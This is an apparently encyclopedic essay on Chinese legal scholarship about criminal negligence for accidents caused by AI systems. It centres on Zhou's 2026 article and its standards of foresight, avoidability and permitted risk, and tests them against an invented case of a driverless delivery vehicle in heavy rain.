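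The Standing Committee ended its next session three days later. It ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports no vote on an AI law. As of 5 December 2026, no Chinese authority is known to have published a draft AI law. If an AI bill needed three reviews and moved at the last Congress's average pace for such bills, it would have to reach the Standing Committee by about May 2027 for Zhou's committee to see it through in its current term.

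## The 2026 article: when AI accidents should be crimes

While ministries worked towards a general law, Zhou considered when someone should go to prison for an accident caused by an AI system, a question that courts may have to answer without such a law. His article *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence") appeared in the Chinese law journal *The Jurist* in July 2026. It is about negligent offences, in which people cause harm unintentionally by failing to take required care. Zhou has long studied the subject and published a book on the duty of care in 1998.

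Deliberate crimes that use AI are easier for courts than accidents, because in an accident nobody chose the harm, and the system may have behaved in a way that nobody predicted. Legal Daily's *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生* (2026) describes a man in Hubei province who helped fraudsters take 60,000 yuan from three elderly people by imitating their grandsons' voices. The court convicted him of ordinary fraud.

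### Zhou's argument

In his abstract, Zhou treats AI accidents as a "human-machine hybrid" problem because using AI always involves humans. This leaves little room for the idea that a machine could be guilty. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* (2022), Pi Yong reports that some Chinese scholars have proposed punishing self-driving cars by deleting their data or destroying them, an idea he rejects.

Zhou then asks courts to concentrate on whether someone could have avoided the harm. Chinese scholars disagree about what makes carelessness criminal. Yang Xufeng (2023) explains in *过失犯的结果回避可能性* that under the older theory, guilt depends on the accused's state of mind, mainly whether they could have foreseen the result. Under the newer theory, even people who could foresee the harm are not guilty if they did what the law required to avoid it. Zhou wants to end this dispute by putting practical problems ahead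 of theoretical systems. But a test based on avoiding harm is much closer to the newer theory, so his solution is not neutral.

In Yang Xufeng's analysis, avoidability involves both whether the precaution was necessary and possible before the accident and whether it would have worked. Zhou had written about the latter in *结果假定发生与过失犯* (2005). One of his examples is a surgeon who leaves his post to take a long-distance call and so delays an operation on a cancer patient who might have died anyway. Zhou argued that when nobody can tell whether proper care would have prevented the harm, the court should acquit if the breach did not clearly increase the danger.

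Foresight still matters in the 2026 article, because people cannot guard against a danger they have no reason to suspect. Zhou's standard is "low-level" foresight, where the danger can be less certain and hard to specify. He thinks this balances encouraging innovation against preventing major accidents. He rejects a stricter requirement of fairly specific foresight, which would probably excuse most AI developers, since they rarely know which situation will make their system fail. He also rejects the view that a mere sense of unease is enough, under which almost anyone who knows that AI sometimes fails could be convicted.

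An older debate about a hotel fire in Japan helps show what such foresight might mean. A guest started the fire by smoking in bed, and 32 people died because the hotel had no sprinklers or fire barriers. Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, notes that the Japanese scholar Nishida generally required specific foresight. Yet Nishida thought the hotel's head needed to foresee only what would happen once a fire broke out, not how it would start. Similarly, the test for a carmaker might be whether it had grounds to expect that its sensors would miss people in certain weather, not whether it could foresee a particular collision.

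Zhou divides the duty of program designers and manufacturers to avoid a harmful result into two parts. They must collect information about risks and use it to prepare a reasonable and systematic plan for removing those risks with the technology of the time. He considers this focus on advance planning the distinctive feature of negligence in an information society. It directs the court's attention to decisions people made long before the accident, which may have happened with no human in control.

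Zhou uses two doctrines to limit punishment. Permitted risk makes some dangers of useful activities lawful if people take proper care. The reliance principle normally lets people trust others to do their part, as a driver with a green light trusts the cross traffic to stop. Both serve the restraint of criminal law, the principle that the state should punish sparingly and only where other legal means are not enough.

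### An invented case: a delivery vehicle in heavy rain

The following case is invented, and its results are inferences from Zhou's abstract and his 2005 article. A driverless delivery vehicle is travelling at 25 km/h in heavy rain when a pedestrian steps into the road 5 metres ahead. The vehicle hits and kills her. Over the previous three months, delivery companies sent the maker 14 reports of the same model braking late for pedestrians in heavy rain.

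Suppose the managers responsible for safety ignored the reports and had no plan for rain. Low-level foresight is easy to show, because the reports described the same kind of danger. The managers could have set the software to slow the vehicle to 10 km/h. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs about 9.5 metres to stop from 25 km/h, but only about 2.4 metres from 10 km/h. The slower vehicle would have stopped in time, so the managers could have avoided the death, and a conviction would be justified.

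The answer is less certain if the pedestrian steps out only 2 metres ahead. Even the slower vehicle would have hit her, but at about 6 km/h instead of 25. She would probably have survived, though no expert could be sure. Zhou's 2005 rule would probably not help the managers, because they clearly increased the danger by ignoring the reports.

Now suppose the managers had studied every report, tested the vehicle in artificial rain, cut its speed to 10 km/h in bad weather and employed staff who could stop it remotely. A sensor fault that no reasonable test would have revealed still kept the vehicle from detecting the pedestrian, and it hit and killed her. The managers knew in general that the vehicle might fail in rain, but their plan was reasonable for the technology of the time, so the remaining danger would count as permitted risk. The family could still claim compensation, because civil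 product liability does not require a crime.

If a supplier had certified the sensors for heavy rain, the maker could reasonably trust the certificate at first, but not after 14 reports had cast doubt on it. The delivery company could usually trust the maker. Wei argues that users have no reason to expect a fully self-driving car to break traffic law if its maker promises that it will obey. The exception is a user who knows that the car may break the law and sends it out anyway. A delivery company that had sent in the reports itself and kept its vehicles running in the rain could therefore be criminally liable too.

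Scholars disagree about whether a person can rely on a machine in the same way. Yang Ning (2025) argues in *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任* that a safety operator who fails to take over from a self-driving system can sometimes use this defence, depending on the level of automation and how the person and system interact. Pi objects that the principle concerns other road users, who have legal duties of their own. A legal duty to take over also implies that the operator should not trust the system completely. Pi's objection is persuasive where the operator's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, but less so if the machine gives no warning and the operator has no time to react.

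### Does following the rules exclude guilt?

Administrative AI rules could help a court decide what care a company owed, though Zhou does not discuss them in the article's abstract. For example, a required safety assessment can show which dangers the company should have looked for, and a technical standard can show what precautions were normal at the time.

Breaking such a rule should not be enough for a conviction. In *法典化时代的刑法典修订* (2021), an article on revising the Criminal Law, Zhou wrote that criminal law should punish only conduct that harms or endangers interests that ultimately belong to individuals. In his view, it does not protect administrative order for its own sake, because administrative penalties are enough for that. If a company failed to file an algorithm with the regulator and nobody was at risk, this implies a fine at most. Sun Guoxiang (2017), in *行政犯违法性判断的从属性和独立性研究*, argues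 similarly that for offences that depend on a breach of administrative law, the court must examine the kind or degree of harm as well as the breach.

Protecting a company because it obeyed the rules is more controversial. Wei would acquit makers who can prove their development and production fully met the mandatory standards, even if an unexplained algorithm caused the accident. But Wei would also convict makers for design defects they could have avoided with a reasonable alternative. The two tests can conflict, because a vehicle may meet every written standard and still have a flaw that its maker knows how to fix.

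Pi gives compliance much less weight, and thinks it makes only the production of the vehicle lawful. A standard covers a limited range of road conditions, and software that keeps learning may change after the sale. Pi also warns that a low standard would be a "licence to kill", because companies could treat compensation as a business cost. Chen Xuan's *注意义务的规范本质与判断标准* (2019) takes a position between the two. Rules help define the duty of care and the limits of permitted risk, but the defence also requires that the accused actually could not have avoided the result.

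Chen Xuan's position fits Zhou's duties best. A duty to collect information would achieve little if a maker could stop once it had met the written standard. In the invented case, the managers who ignored 14 reports should not escape liability because no regulation mentioned heavy rain. Compliance should be strong evidence of proper care, but not a complete defence for people who knew of a danger the rules didn't cover.

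A specific assurance from a regulator deserves more weight. In 2021 Zhou praised guidance from national prosecutors on internet finance cases, under which suspects should not be treated as criminals if they had relied on a regulator's opinion and been genuinely misled by it. He suggested adopting similar rules in the Criminal Law. By analogy, managers could have a defence if a regulator had told them in writing that their plan for rain was adequate, provided they had not hidden the reports.

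### Existing crimes or new ones

Pi does not think existing offences can deal with self-driving cars. Manufacturers do not drive, so the offence of causing a traffic accident does not fit them. The offence of making products that fail safety standards is of little use where no suitable standard exists. Pi would therefore make manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a vehicle's life. They would have to monitor and update the software, prevent it from changing itself without authorisation, and intervene remotely in an emergency. A manufacturer that refused to do this would commit a crime if the circumstances were serious.

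Both men would require manufacturers to learn about risks and act on them, but Zhou places these duties within negligence doctrine and does not propose a new offence in his abstract. He also accepts permitted risk, which Pi rejects because manufacturers would get most of the benefit while the public suffered the injuries. Pi's offence might be easier to prove, because prosecutors could focus on the refusal instead of showing that a precaution would have saved a particular person. Companies would also know more clearly what they must do under it.

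Wei, by contrast, thinks existing crimes can cover manufacturers, including negligently causing death if the traffic offence does not apply. Wei also rejects opaque algorithms as an excuse. On this view, manufacturers must be able to explain how their systems decide, and they can be guilty without having foreseen the exact chain of events. Otherwise a company could escape punishment by making its software more complicated. Wei's claim that full transparency is already technically possible is too optimistic, but the argument does not depend on it. Managers who cannot explain why a vehicle fails to detect pedestrians in the rain can still slow it down.

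Chen Wei, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, made the most restrained proposal. Chen Wei told Legal Daily that China should rely first on administrative law and use criminal law as a backstop. Companies would have to file their algorithms and pass safety assessments, and prosecutors would step in only after serious violations that caused major harm. Chen Jingchun, another professor in the same report, saw no need for a major revision of the criminal law. The weakness of Chen Wei's model is that it depends on the rules being complete. The managers in the invented case might go unpunished if no rule required them to act on near-miss reports.

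A similar debate exists about data. Wang and Dai (2026), in *数据安全行刑衔接的立法梳理与规范优化*, argue that the line between data violations and data crimes is blurred partly because China passed criminal provisions before administrative ones. They recommend starting with administrative law. In his 2021 article, Zhou discussed this area as part of online crime. He thought the internet had created new threats to personal information, property and safety, and he defended the existing offences as an effective response. Despite his restraint, he also supported new minor offences in fields including network security, but he warned lawmakers against criminalising conduct whose harm was still unclear.

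He was firmer about where to put new crimes. The scholar Zhang Mingkai had criticised China's practice of keeping offences in a single criminal code and wanted to put some of them in other statutes. Zhou replied that China had tried this before 1997, when 107 civil, administrative and economic laws contained criminal provisions, with inconsistent results. He feared that each new administrative law would add several new crimes. This implies that a comprehensive AI law should not contain its own offences, though Zhou did not mention AI legislation in this argument. If so, the need to punish dangerous conduct is not a strong reason to hurry the law, because lawmakers could amend the Criminal Law separately.

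### Could a court apply Zhou's standard?

In 2021, Zhou wrote that ordinary people must be able to tell what criminal law forbids. He criticised vague phrases such as "serious circumstances", which he found in more than a third of the articles defining specific crimes. "Low-level foresight" does not meet this standard well. Almost every AI developer knows that its system might cause some kind of accident, so the phrase would exclude few defendants unless courts required evidence of a recognisable type of danger.

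The duty to plan is easier to apply, because companies leave records when they carry it out. A court can check which reports a company received, what tests it ran and why it rejected a precaution. Zhou's reference to the technology of the time also helps prevent judgement by hindsight. Wei is less careful about this when discussing the death of Joshua Brown, whose car crashed while its automated system was driving. The carmaker improved its software soon afterwards, and Wei concludes that the flaw was an avoidable design defect. But the quick repair shows only that engineers could fix the problem once they knew about it. Under Zhou's duty to collect information, there is also the question of whether they should have known earlier.

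Deciding who should answer for the failure is harder. *容许风险与自动驾驶场景中的注意义务* (2024), an article on self-driving cars, argues that foreseeability and avoidability cannot define the duty of care by themselves, and that the law should first divide the risks fairly among developers, manufacturers, sellers, users and other road users. That criticism applies to Zhou's standard too. If the delivery companies in the invented case had never sent their reports to the maker, the supplier might have known the sensors' limits while only the delivery companies knew about the near misses. Zhou names designers and manufacturers, but his abstract contains no rule for dividing responsibility between them or among a company's employees.

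Wei repeatedly writes of manufacturers proving that they met the standards or could not have avoided the accident, but in a Chinese criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt. Prosecutors would need access to the company's records and experts who could say what a reasonable manufacturer would have done. They could prove guilt when managers had ignored repeated warnings, but close cases would be difficult without detailed technical standards. Chu Chencheng (2018), in *自动汽车程序设计中解决“电车难题”的刑法正当性*, proposes that legislation set the duty of utmost care that makers must meet before they can claim permitted risk. Lawmakers could set this duty for vehicles in a traffic law, with agencies supplying the technical details, without first passing a comprehensive AI law.
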